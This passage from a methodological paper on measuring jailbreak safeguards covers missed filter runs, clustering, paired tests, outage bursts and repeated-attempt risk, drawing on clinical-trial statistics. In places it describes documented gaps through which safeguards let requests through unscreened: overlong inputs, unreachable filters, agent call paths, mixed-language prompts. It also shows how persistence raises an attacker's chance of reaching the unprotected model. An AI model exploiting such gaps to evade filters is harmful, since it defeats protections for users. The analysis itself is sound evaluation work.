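The baseline arm can help detect this problem because it runs the same prompts without the safeguard. With 329 runs per arm, about 66 baseline runs use long prompts and produce 29 jailbreaks (44%), while 263 use short prompts and produce 37 (14%). An evaluator who knows which prompts missed the safeguard in the other arm would easily see this difference. Another warning sign is a high share of the safeguard arm's jailbreaks coming from missed runs. In this example, that share would be a third with independent misses, but it is 58% when all long prompts miss.

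This check reveals vulnerability but not how much the safeguard would help. If no long prompt gets the safeguard, the test can't show what the safeguard would do for long prompts. The average benefit over the whole set would be 4.8 points if the safeguard does nothing for long prompts and 13.6 points if it stops every long attack. Ten thousand more runs through the same broken path would not narrow that range.

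Dividing the measured difference by 0.8 to undo the dilution recovers the average benefit only when the covariance is zero. In the first row of the table above, this gives 6 points, the benefit for short prompts, and in the last row it gives 11. Two evaluators could therefore test the same safeguard on the same prompts with the same miss share, apply this correction, and get estimates that differ by nearly a factor of two. Raudenbush and colleagues describe this problem for programmes whose organisers recruit different kinds of participants.

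### Sicker patients stop their pills

Clinical trialists call the medical version of this problem informative noncompliance. Standard sample size methods assume that if 10% of patients have stopped taking the drug, those patients will have about 10% of the later deaths or heart attacks. Five large trials of heart and kidney drugs, SOLVD-Treatment, SOLVD-Prevention, RENAAL, LIFE and OPTIMAAL, contradict this assumption. They enrolled almost 23,000 patients in total, and in every trial, patients who had stopped the study drug had a higher risk of the outcome being measured, from 2.6 to 5.0 times that of patients still taking it.

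These ratios come from Cox regression, which compares, at each point in time, the risk of patients who have stopped taking the drug with that of patients who haven't. Patients count as taking the drug until seven days after their last dose, because someone who has a stroke and dies in hospital four days later will also have stopped taking pills.

Counting deaths at the end of a trial can hide the problem. Suppose that in an invented three-year trial, patients who have stopped treatment die at exactly twice the rate of those still on it. By the end, 11.4% of the patients who stopped have died, compared with 14.4% of the others, because patients who die early have had little time to stop. A jailbreak test can have the same problem if each conversation continues until the attack succeeds. Conversations in which the attack fails last longer, which gives a safeguard check more chances to time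 out, so misses can look harmless when they aren't.

In the SOLVD and RENAAL trials, patients who stopped taking a placebo had roughly the same increase in risk as those who stopped the real drug. Stopping a placebo is very unlikely to be dangerous, so the increase probably arose because sicker patients were more likely to stop, rather than because stopping the drug harmed them. In the check described above, the baseline arm serves the same purpose as the placebo group.

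Switching between treatments can shrink a trial's measured difference much more when the sickest patients are the ones who switch. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 8%, and a fifth of each group switches immediately to the other group's treatment. If the switchers are typical patients, the measured rates are 9.6% and 8.4%, a difference of 1.2 points. Now suppose the switchers are the sickest patients, with a risk of 20% untreated and 16% treated, while everyone else's risks are 7.5% and 6%. The drug still cuts each patient's risk by the same proportion, but the measured rates are 9.2% and 8.8%, a difference of 0.4 points.

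Both groups contain switchers here, so the formula needs a second covariance, for contamination:

measured difference = (1−d−c)·(average benefit) − Cov(miss chance, benefit) − Cov(contamination chance, benefit)

With d = c = 0.2 and an average benefit of 2 points, the first term is 1.2 points. Each covariance is 0.2 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, and subtracting both leaves 0.4 points. A safeguard that halves every jailbreak rate lowers it by the most points on the most vulnerable prompts, so a positive covariance is more worrying than a negative one whenever misses and vulnerability have a common cause.

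In a less extreme calculation for the same 10% and 8%, a trial with 90% power needs 8,600 patients if nobody stops treatment. If 15% of each group stop, it needs 11,890 patients when their risk is typical and 16,330 when their risk is twice that of the others. If a trial enrolled 11,890 patients and those who stopped had twice the risk, its power would be 79% instead of 90%. In simulations of trials with yes-or-no outcomes, Mo and colleagues also found that power was lower when the factor behind noncompliance had a stronger effect on treatment failure.

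According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, analysts can rarely recover this lost power without unverifiable assumptions, so the planned sample size should allow for the loss. For a safeguard test, that requires forecasting which prompts will miss the safeguard as well as how many.

### Documented links between prompts and misses

In a deployed AI system, the link between a prompt and a miss comes from engineering limits, and vendors document some of these.

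Long prompts are the clearest case. Model Armor is a Google service that checks prompts and answers for jailbreaks and other problems. According to Google Cloud, its jailbreak filter screens text up to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. If the filter finds no match in a longer text, it returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of NO_MATCH_FOUND. The service doesn't scan files over 4 MB at all. These misses leave a distinct code, so an evaluator who saves the filter's results can count them.

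Few jailbreak test sets contain prompts of that length, but the limit used to be much lower. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* put it at 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 from July 2025 and 65,536 from August 2026. A 20,000-token prompt was therefore over the limit in July 2026 but well within it in September. An evaluator who repeats an old test with the same prompts may find fewer jailbreaks just because the limit rose.

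According to the release notes, until 27 February 2026 Model Armor also skipped a request if the customer had stated its language and Model Armor detected a different one. Prompts that mix languages seem the most likely to have been skipped this way, though the notes give no figures.

The route a request takes matters too. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a setup in which the platform automatically sends prompts to the filter. This setup can't screen prompts that contain documents such as PDFs, so a developer has to send those to the filter separately. The platform also lets requests through unscreened when the filter is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region.

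Agents can have a similar gap. In the Microsoft support forum thread *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) reported that a custom filter on a GPT-4.1 deployment never triggered when an agent used the model. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked in direct tests but not when the same model was called through an agent, and that the company was still investigating the cause. One forum thread shows that this can happen, but not how often. The gap would matter a great deal to an evaluator who sends simple prompts directly and long tasks through an agent, because all the misses would be on the long tasks.

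### What remains conjecture

These documents show that some kinds of prompt are more likely to miss a safeguard. The covariance also depends on whether the safeguard would have helped more on those prompts, which the documents don't show. None of them compares jailbreak rates with and without the filter for long and short inputs. The 44% and 14% in the example are invented, and the safeguard could instead help less on the prompts that are more likely to miss it.

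The link between timeouts and prompt length is also partly conjecture. Microsoft documents that a request completes unfiltered if the filter can't finish in time, and long texts plausibly take longer to check. But a filter could check pieces of a text in parallel, or its delays could come mainly from traffic. An evaluator can test for the link by plotting the share of runs that miss the safeguard against prompt length.

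Server load is the least certain of the commonly suspected causes. A busy server should slow the checks and so produce more misses, but this creates a covariance only if the prompts sent at busy times differ from the rest. That can happen when a script sends its prompts in file order and the file is sorted by type of attack. If a ten-minute slowdown coincides with the biological weapons prompts, the misses will be concentrated there even though nothing about those prompts caused them. Shuffling the prompts is easy and removes this link on average.

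An overloaded test may lose runs or miss the safeguard, depending on the cause. Google Cloud limits Model Armor to 1,200 queries per minute per project by default. In the agent platform's blocking mode, the integration reports quota problems as errors, but it lets requests through unscreened if the connection fails.

### From test prompts to real attackers

A measured difference in jailbreak rates is an average over the test's prompts under the test's conditions. Suppose an evaluator correctly finds that the safeguard runs on short prompts and misses every long one. The safeguard's effect in real use then depends on how many long prompts people send.

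| Share of long prompts | Rate without the safeguard | Rate with the safeguard as it runs | Rate if it never missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.5% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| 20% (the test) | 20.0% | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| 100% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 18.0% |

The misses hardly matter for a population that rarely sends long prompts. But attackers who notice that long prompts work better will send more of them, and in the last row the safeguard has no effect. The test's 15.2% applies only to an attacker who sends long prompts 20% of the time.

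Test conditions can differ from those in deployment. An evaluator who sends a thousand prompts at once may overload a filter that handles ordinary traffic well, and so overstate the miss share. One who tests on a quiet server may understate it. Settings can differ too. The command that connects Model Armor to Google's agent platform leaves it in inspect-only mode, in which it reports attacks but doesn't block them. An evaluator who turns on blocking for the test will measure protection that customers with the default settings don't have.

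The safeguard may change after the test even if its settings stay the same. On 18 September 2026, Google Cloud moved the "Stable" label in most regions to version 3 of the filter, and configurations that used the label upgraded automatically. Tests run in August therefore measured a filter that most of those customers no longer use, and tests that began before the change and ended after it combined results from two filters.

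Disputes about whether a test represents real use are often about how persistently the tester prompts the model. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates before the American midterm elections. In Bot Mutiny, all five chatbots declined when first asked, so a test that stopped after one prompt would have found no failures. After two or three prompts, four of them gave lists of candidates to at least some of the invented voters.

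OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting choices appeared in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations during one week in September. The typical user is a sensible standard for voting advice, where the harm depends on how many people receive it. But if someone wants help with a biological weapon, a single success may be enough to cause harm, so the relevant user is the one who keeps trying.

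### Many attempts

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of missing the safeguard, the chance that at least one attempt misses it is 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and 98% for 200. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore have a good chance of reaching the unprotected model, even when the misses barely affect a comparison of two average jailbreak rates.

An attacker who reaches the unprotected model may still not get the harmful help. If that model gives the help on 20% of attempts, each attempt has a 0.4% chance of both missing the safeguard and succeeding. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 18%, even if the safeguard stops every attack it checks.

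The 64% also depends on the misses being independent from one attempt to the next. If 2% of prompts always miss and the others never do, repeating the same prompt 50 times leaves the chance at 2%, although trying 50 different prompts brings it back to 64%. (Outages, which make misses come in bursts, fall somewhere in between.)

The same reasoning applies to jailbreak rates in general. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each harmful request as having its own success rate per attempt, θ, and assume that these rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The chance that N attempts on a request all fail is (1−θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the requests gives, for large N:

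share of requests broken within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests still unbroken shrinks as N^(−α), so α sets the pace, and α in turn depends on how many requests have a θ close to zero. The single-attempt jailbreak rate is the mean of θ, which says little about that. In each row below, the rate for one attempt is 10%:

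| How the 10% is spread over the requests | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 10% rate | 65% | 99% |
| Moderate spread (α = 1, β = 9) | 53% | 85% |
| Wide spread (α = 0.2, β = 1.8) | 34% | 51% |
| A tenth of requests always succeed, the rest never | 10% | 10% |

So two variants with equal jailbreak rates in an ordinary test can differ greatly against a persistent attacker, and a variant that does better in the ordinary test can do worse against that attacker. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate after 15 attempts.

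They also tested whether 100 attempts per request can predict the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts, using 159 harmful requests, two models, three attacks and two judges. The obvious method, extrapolating from each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and never too high. Fitting the Beta distribution to the counts and anchoring the prediction to the share already broken within 100 attempts cut the average error to 1.66 points.

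The obvious method fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000.

Missed safeguards raise the jailbreak rate on the prompts where it would otherwise be near zero. If a safeguard, whenever it runs, always fails on a tenth of the prompts and stops every attempt on the rest, the jailbreak rate is 10% for either one attempt or 50. Now suppose that 2% of attempts independently miss the safeguard, and that 11.1% of attempts at the prompts it would have stopped succeed against the unprotected model, which keeps the baseline rate at 20%. The single-attempt rate rises only to 10.2%, a change that would take more than 350,000 runs per arm to detect, but the rate for 50 attempts nearly doubles, to 19.5%.

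An evaluator can estimate this risk by sending each prompt several times and fitting the distribution. However, Feng and colleagues caution that α and β describe the chosen requests, attack, model and judge, and that the extrapolation may change if the requests do. The method also assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, which fails when an outage removes the safeguard from many attempts in a row.

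## Repeated prompts, paired tests and shared outages

The sample size formulas so far assume that the results of different runs are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by sending the same prompt many times or by sending many runs in quick succession through the same servers.

### What repeated prompts are worth

Suppose an evaluator sends each prompt *m* times to one variant. Each score has variance p(1−p), and two scores from the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *m* variances and m(m−1) covariances, each equal to ρ·p(1−p). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the prompt's average score:

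variance = [p(1−p)/m] · [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for *m* unrelated runs. The second, the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is when the *m* runs are related. Averaging over many prompts divides the variance by the number of prompts but doesn't change the design effect.

With 50 prompts, 20 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 runs therefore give as much information about the jailbreak rate as 1,000/10.5, or about 95, independent runs. At a rate of 20%, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, while the formula for independent runs gives 1.3. More runs of each prompt would barely help, because 50 prompts at ρ = 0.5 cannot give more information than 50/0.5 = 100 independent runs.

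| How 1,000 runs are divided | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 prompts, 2 times | 909 | 667 |
| 200 prompts, 5 times | 714 | 333 |
| 100 prompts, 10 times | 526 | 182 |
| 50 prompts, 20 times | 345 | 95 |

These figures apply when the prompts represent a larger population of attacks. If the evaluator cares only about these 50 prompts, the differences between them no longer add error, and the standard error falls to 0.9 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares that case to a driving test with a published list of questions. Attackers aren't limited to the tested prompts, so a safeguard test usually needs the larger standard error.

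Repeats are still useful for measuring how success rates vary between requests. Feng and colleagues fit a distribution to these rates. When they simulated a budget of 10,000 runs, they estimated the distribution's parameter α most precisely with about 1,000 requests and 10 attempts at each. One attempt per request would give the best estimate of the average rate, but it can't show how the rates are spread.

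### How closely repeats resemble each other

The correlation ρ is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same jailbreak rate, and 1 if each prompt either always works or never does.

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical values of ρ for trials that assign whole teaching programmes or clinical sites to an arm. Prompts seem to differ much more than classes of students do. When the jailbreak rates of individual requests follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, ρ = 1/(1+α+β), so the 12 fits that Feng and colleagues published imply values from about 0.06 to 0.63. The lowest values come from an attack that scrambles the wording anew on each attempt, and repeats of identical text would probably be more alike. Wang finds that Beta(p, 1−p) describes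 many tests of coding and mathematics well, which implies ρ = 0.5, but nobody has shown that this holds for jailbreaks.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts on different runs. Larsen concludes that single runs are unreliable, which is fair for judging an individual prompt. But most repeats added little information. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the time overall. If its runs had been independent, only about 2.5% of prompts would have produced the same verdict all 20 times, but 68% did.

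Runs can also be related when their wording differs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 attacks to 264 harmful requests and tested eight models. If every attack used every request, each model faced 2,904 attack prompts, 11 for each request. These would be equivalent to 484 unrelated runs at ρ = 0.5 and 1,452 at ρ = 0.1. The lower correlation may be closer to the truth, since two different attacks on one request have less in common than two copies of one prompt.

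### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can analyse a finished test without knowing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought clustered standard errors, a standard method in the social sciences, into language model evaluation. Here, all runs of one prompt form a cluster. For each cluster, the evaluator adds up the differences between its scores and the overall average, then squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of runs. If scores within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their differences add up before the squaring and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the result is close to the usual standard error.

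The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the usual one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5. The formula ρ = (design effect − 1)/(*m* − 1), which *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* applies to doctors' patients, then gives ρ ≈ 0.28 with *m* = 10. An evaluator can estimate ρ the same way from a small pilot to plan the main test. If some prompts have more runs than others, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average for *m* when the numbers vary little, or the maximum to be cautious.

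Later work has mostly made these methods easier to apply. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes clustered and paired errors from the output of common evaluation tools, using routines it describes as decades old. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) computes its errors by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, so that related answers stay together.

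Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, because this changes the model under test and can turn variation between runs of the same prompt into variation between prompts, which more repeats cannot reduce. A prompt that works 60% of the time at normal temperature may work every time at zero, and one that works 40% of the time may never work.

### Sending the same prompts to both variants

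Differences between prompts add error to the estimate of a single variant's jailbreak rate, but they largely cancel in a comparison if both variants are tested on the same prompts. An unusually effective set of attacks raises both rates and changes the gap between them much less.

The simplest paired design sends each prompt once to each variant. In the running example, the results might be:

| | Jailbreak with the safeguard | No jailbreak with the safeguard | Total |
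|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak at baseline | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| No jailbreak at baseline | 3% | 77% | 80% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

McNemar's test compares the 13% and the 3% of prompts that succeed against just one variant, since only these show a difference between the variants. If the safeguard does nothing, each of these prompts is equally likely to fall in either group, so the two groups should be about the same size.

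To find the sample size, give each prompt a difference score: 1 if it succeeds only at baseline, −1 if it succeeds only with the safeguard, and 0 otherwise. Call the shares of the first two groups *u* and *v*. The average difference score is u−v, here 10 points, and the average squared score is u+v. The variance is therefore u+v−(u−v)², or 0.15, compared with 0.25 for two unrelated arms. If the safeguard does nothing, u equals v and the variance is simply u+v. Setting the threshold and the power as before gives:

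number of prompts = [1.960·√(u+v) + 0.842·√(u+v−(u−v)²)]² / (u−v)²

For u = 0.13 and v = 0.03, this is (0.784 + 0.326)²/0.01, or 124 prompts. The test needs 248 runs in all, against 398 without pairing. The saving depends on how far the two variants agree about which prompts work:

| Only at baseline | Only with the safeguard | Prompts | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 77 | 154 |
| 13% | 3% | 124 | 248 |
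| 15% | 5% | 155 | 310 |
| 18% | 8% | 202 | 404 |

The last row shows what two unrelated arms would produce. Pairing doesn't help in that case, but it does almost no harm. The evaluator has to use the paired test, because an ordinary two-proportion test on the same 124 prompts has only about 63% power. Its threshold allows for differences between prompts that pairing has already cancelled out.

With 124 prompts, only about 20 will succeed against just one variant. With so few, the bell-curve approximation slightly overstates the test's power, and an exact McNemar's test has about 77% power. Lost runs also shrink the sample more in a paired test, because losing one run makes its partner unusable. If each arm independently loses 10% of its runs, only 81% of the pairs are complete, so the evaluator has to start with 154 prompts to end up with 124 complete pairs.

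Pairing produces similar gains in real evaluations. Across many pairs of models, Wang finds that the paired variance is usually close to p(1−p), the variance of one model's scores. That is about half the variance two unrelated arms would give. In the running example, the paired variance is 0.15 and p(1−p) is 0.16. On a coding test with 164 questions, pairing lowers the gap needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it further, to 2–4 points.

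### Repeats in a paired test

Averaging helps here because pairing removes much of the variation between prompts and leaves the randomness in individual answers, which repeats can reduce. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts when each goes *m* times to each variant:

number of prompts = (1.960 + 0.842)² · [ω² + (σ₀² + σ₁²)/m] / (p₀−p₁)²

Here ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the safeguard's true benefit. σ₀² and σ₁² are the average variances of repeated scores on one prompt, at baseline and with the safeguard. If ρ = 0.5 in both arms, the running example has ω² = 0.025, σ₀² = 0.08 and σ₁² = 0.045:

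| Runs per prompt on each variant | Prompts | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 236 |
| 2 | 69 | 276 |
| 5 | 40 | 400 |
| 10 | 30 | 600 |

(The first row is slightly below 124 because this formula uses one variance for both the threshold and the power.) New prompts are still better than repeats when they are available. But an evaluator with only 40 good attack prompts can send each one five times to each variant and still have about 80% power. With the earlier 50 prompts, each sent 20 times to each variant, an evaluator can detect a difference of about 7 points. If each variant had its own 50 prompts, the detectable difference would be about 14 points.

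Repeating prompts can't reduce ω². If the safeguard helps greatly on some prompts and does nothing on others, the test needs enough prompts to estimate the average benefit. The formula in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* leaves out this variation. It gives a design effect of 1−ρ when every cluster is split evenly between the arms, which is correct only if the benefit is the same in every cluster. Miller's worked example uses 1/9 for ω², but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed from 969 to 727.

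Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, used this design to study attacks that hide harmful requests in images. They kept the written instruction identical, sent the same 313 prompts in each condition, drew three answers per prompt and averaged them before testing. When they replaced images related to the request with unrelated ones, one model's jailbreak rate fell by about 12 percentage points. A permutation test, which swaps the condition labels at random within each prompt to see how large a gap chance can produce, gave p = 0.0001 for that drop. They labelled their single-draw results as descriptive and disclosed that they chose the three-draw rule after seeing those results.

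### What a miss does to a pair

When a run misses the safeguard, its pair contains two baseline runs of the same prompt, which on average show no difference. Independent misses at rate d therefore multiply the expected difference by 1−d, whether or not the runs are paired.

The effect of misses on the variance depends on how consistent the baseline model is. At ρ = 0.5 and a baseline rate of 20%, two baseline runs of the same prompt disagree 16% of the time, 8% in each direction. With 20% misses, *u* becomes 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 8% = 12%, and *v* becomes 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 8% = 4%. The test then needs 194 prompts, or 388 runs, compared with 658 runs for two unrelated arms with the same misses. If the baseline model always gave the same result on the same prompt, pairs with a miss would add no disagreement and 155 prompts would be enough.

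Pairing the variants on the same prompts does not correct for runs that miss the safeguard on the prompts where it would have helped most, because only one variant loses its protection in those runs.

### When misses come in bursts

A classifier that goes down usually stays down for a while, so all the runs sent during the outage miss the safeguard. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 safeguard runs in five batches of 40, and each batch has a 20% chance of falling in an outage. The expected share of misses is 20%, the same as if runs missed separately, but the standard deviation of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8/5), or about 18 percentage points, compared with 3 points for separate misses. About a third of such tests have no misses at all. In 6% of them, at least three batches miss, which shrinks the expected difference in jailbreak rates from 10 points to 4 or less.

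Averaged over many possible tests, bursts raise the number of runs needed for a comparison with an unprotected baseline only from 329 per arm to about 350. Two safeguard runs in the same batch have a correlation of just 0.015, because a miss raises the chance of a jailbreak by only 10 points. The design effect in the safeguard arm is about 1.6. An evaluator who runs only one test may still be unlucky, and should therefore report both the expected and the actual miss share.

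Bursts do far more damage when both variants should carry a safeguard. Suppose each has a 10% jailbreak rate when protected and 60% when not. The correlation within a batch is then 0.25, and the design effect is 10.75. If the two variants have outages at different times, an ordinary test with 200 runs on each will give a false positive more than half the time, even though the safeguards are equally good.

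Alternating runs between the two variants throughout the test is an easy remedy. If both variants use the same classifier server, an outage then removes the safeguard from both for the same share of runs. The misses still dilute the comparison, but they no longer bias it towards either variant. If an evaluator instead tests one variant in the morning and the other in the afternoon, an afternoon outage will look like a weakness of the second variant.

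Alternating the arms also helps when only one has a safeguard. An outage lasting 40 runs then covers about 20 safeguard runs, so the 200 safeguard runs span ten such periods instead of five, and the standard deviation of the miss share falls from 18 points to 13. Alternating also makes changes in server load or in the judge affect both arms alike, but it can't balance an outage in a classifier that only one variant uses.

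Repeats of a prompt also need to be spread out over time. If a script sends all 20 repeats in a row, one outage can leave all of them without the safeguard. The analysis can account for such outages by clustering standard errors by batch, but five batches are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Jailbreaks that have to succeed every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) treat the variation between repeats as a fault in the jailbreak rate itself. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two judge models and five random seeds per attack. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if it was rated harmful in all *k* evaluations. Their abstract reports that the success rate falls by up to 30 points when a jailbreak has to succeed more than once, while the detailed results give a fall of 12 to 24 points when *k* rises from one to ten. The success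 rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%.

They conclude that ordinary jailbreak rates are inflated. But a stricter rule can only lower the count, and the two rules measure different things. A prompt that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed in all of ten independent tests only 11% of the time, but 80% is still the correct rate for a single attempt. An evaluator comparing two variants can use either rule, as long as it is the same for both. PAIR's results also show how strongly correlated the verdicts are, because ten independent verdicts, each with a 96% chance of being harmful, would all be harmful only 66% of the time.

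Most of the variation in this study came from the judge. With the judge's temperature at zero, one evaluation and ten evaluations gave the same success rate in every configuration. But judging the same answer repeatedly gives no new information about how the model would answer next time.

Monteuuis and colleagues calculate Wilson intervals from 5,000 pairs of prompt and seed (1,000 prompts with five seeds each) and treat all the pairs as unrelated. At ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the pairs are equivalent to about 1,667 unrelated runs and the intervals should be 1.7 times as wide. For a success rate of 80%, the margin would grow from 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

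That change is modest, but another passage refers to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". Nearly all the percentages in the results are even numbers, as they would be with ten prompts and five seeds, where each of the 50 prompt-seed pairs accounts for two percentage points. If those results come from ten prompts, the margin at ρ = 0.5 is about 19 points, and many of the reported differences between attacks could be due to chance.

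### One judge, one wording

All the runs in a test may share a judge model and the wording of its instructions. If that judge is unusually strict, it will affect every score, and more runs will not average the effect out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the variation that comes from such choices. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this variation, so the full errors were roughly two to three times as large.

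As with the judge's other errors, part of this error cancels when the evaluator compares two variants, but the measured gap might still be larger or smaller with another judge. The evaluator can check for this by scoring the same answers with a second judge and reworded instructions, which requires no new runs on either variant.

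## Which runs to analyse: all of them, only the protected ones, or a corrected estimate

An evaluator who finds missed safeguards in a finished test can leave those runs in the comparison, drop them, or leave them in and correct the result. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. The operating effect is how much the safeguard lowers the jailbreak rate when it runs, which matters to the people who build it. The delivered effect is how much the whole system lowers the rate, misses included, which matters to the people who rely on it. (Clinical trialists call these efficacy and effectiveness.)

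Part of the dispute over testing election answers through developer interfaces came from confusing the two. The API tests could not show how well the chatbots' safeguards worked. But developers build apps on the API, and the people using those apps got the unprotected answers, so for them the tests measured the right thing. (Anthropic told Proof News that it hoped to improve the API's controls later.)

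The delivered effect in a test applies to deployment only if the safeguard misses the same share of requests there. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, note that people in a drug trial may stop taking the drug more readily than later patients, because the drug has not yet been shown to work. Suppose a safeguard has a 10-point effect on the runs it reaches, and misses 20% of runs in a test but 2% of requests in deployment. If the misses are independent, its delivered effect is 8 points in the test and 9.8 in deployment.

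An evaluator can also measure the delivered share separately. Anthropic gave two models more than 200 prompts about the 2026 midterms, each in three variations, and counted how often each model searched the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The same kind of count would work for a jailbreak safeguard.

### Three analyses when misses are independent

In the running example with 20% independent misses, each arm has 329 runs, and about 66 runs in the safeguard arm miss the safeguard. The as-assigned analysis keeps all the runs and compares jailbreak rates of 20% for the baseline and 12% for the safeguard arm. The protected-only analysis, which trialists call per protocol, drops the 66 misses and compares the baseline's 20% with a rate of 10% in the remaining 263 safeguard runs.

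The third analysis keeps every run and divides the measured difference by the share of safeguard runs that got the safeguard:

corrected difference = (baseline rate − safeguard-arm rate) / (1−d)

If a fraction c of baseline runs also got the safeguard, the divisor is 1−d−c. Economists call this method instrumental variables. The instrument here is the assignment to an arm, because it changes whether a run gets the safeguard but affects the score in no other way.

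| Analysis | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assigned | 8 points | 2.84 | 2.8 | 80% |
| Protected only | 10 points | 2.88 | 3.5 | 92% |
| Corrected | 10 points | 3.54 | 2.8 | 80% |

The as-assigned figure is the delivered effect, which counts all runs, including those that missed the safeguard. The other two figures estimate the operating effect, which is the effect when the safeguard is active. The correction multiplies both the difference and its standard error by 1.25, so the evidence against "no effect" stays the same.

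*Towards Personalized Causal Inference of Medication Response in Mobile Health* (Chaibub Neto, Prentice and colleagues, 2016) shows that the as-assigned and corrected analyses can give exactly the same p-value. Its test shuffles the outcomes at random many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an effect at least as large as the observed one. The corrected effect is the as-assigned effect divided by a number that shuffling doesn't change, so the count is the same for both. In the paper's example, the effect was 0.902 as assigned and 1.433 corrected, and in both analyses 5,013 of 100,000 shuffles gave an effect at least that large.

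Analysing only the protected runs works better here because independent misses are like runs lost at random. Dropping them removes runs that dilute the difference between the variants and keeps the comparison fair, so 227 runs per arm would be enough for 80% power. This smaller sample is enough only if the misses are independent.

Both estimates of the operating effect also depend on an accurate record of misses. If the evaluator's log includes only half of the misses, the protected-only estimate and the corrected estimate are both 8.9 points instead of 10.

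### When every long prompt misses

Now suppose that every long prompt misses the safeguard and no short one does. The jailbreak rates are the same as before, falling from 14% to 8% for short prompts and from 44% to 18% for long ones when the safeguard applies. The average benefit over the whole prompt set is still 10 points. Comparing all runs as assigned gives a difference of 4.8 points, analysing only the protected runs gives 12, and the corrected estimate is 6.

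The 12-point difference compares different sets of prompts. The protected runs all use short prompts, while the baseline also includes long ones, which raise its rate from 14% to 20%. The safeguard's effect on short prompts therefore accounts for 6 of the 12 points, and the baseline's long prompts account for the other 6.

The corrected estimate avoids this mistake. Long prompts make up a fifth of each arm and have a 44% jailbreak rate in both, so they cancel when the evaluator subtracts one arm from the other. The difference is therefore 80% of the six-point effect on short prompts, and dividing by 0.8 recovers the six points. But that figure leaves out the long prompts, whose larger benefit brings the average across all prompts to 10 points.

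Econometricians call the six points a local average treatment effect, or the average effect among compliers. Compliers are units that get the treatment if and only if they are assigned to it. Athey and Imbens stress that the data contain no treated outcomes for units that never take the treatment, so extending the result to those units requires further assumptions.

In less extreme patterns, the estimates lie closer together:

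| Miss chance (long, short prompts) | As assigned | Protected only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 4.8 points | 12.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 50%, 12.5% | 6.8 points | 10.8 points | 8.5 points |
| 20%, 20% | 8.0 points | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0%, 25% | 8.8 points | 9.5 points | 11.0 points |

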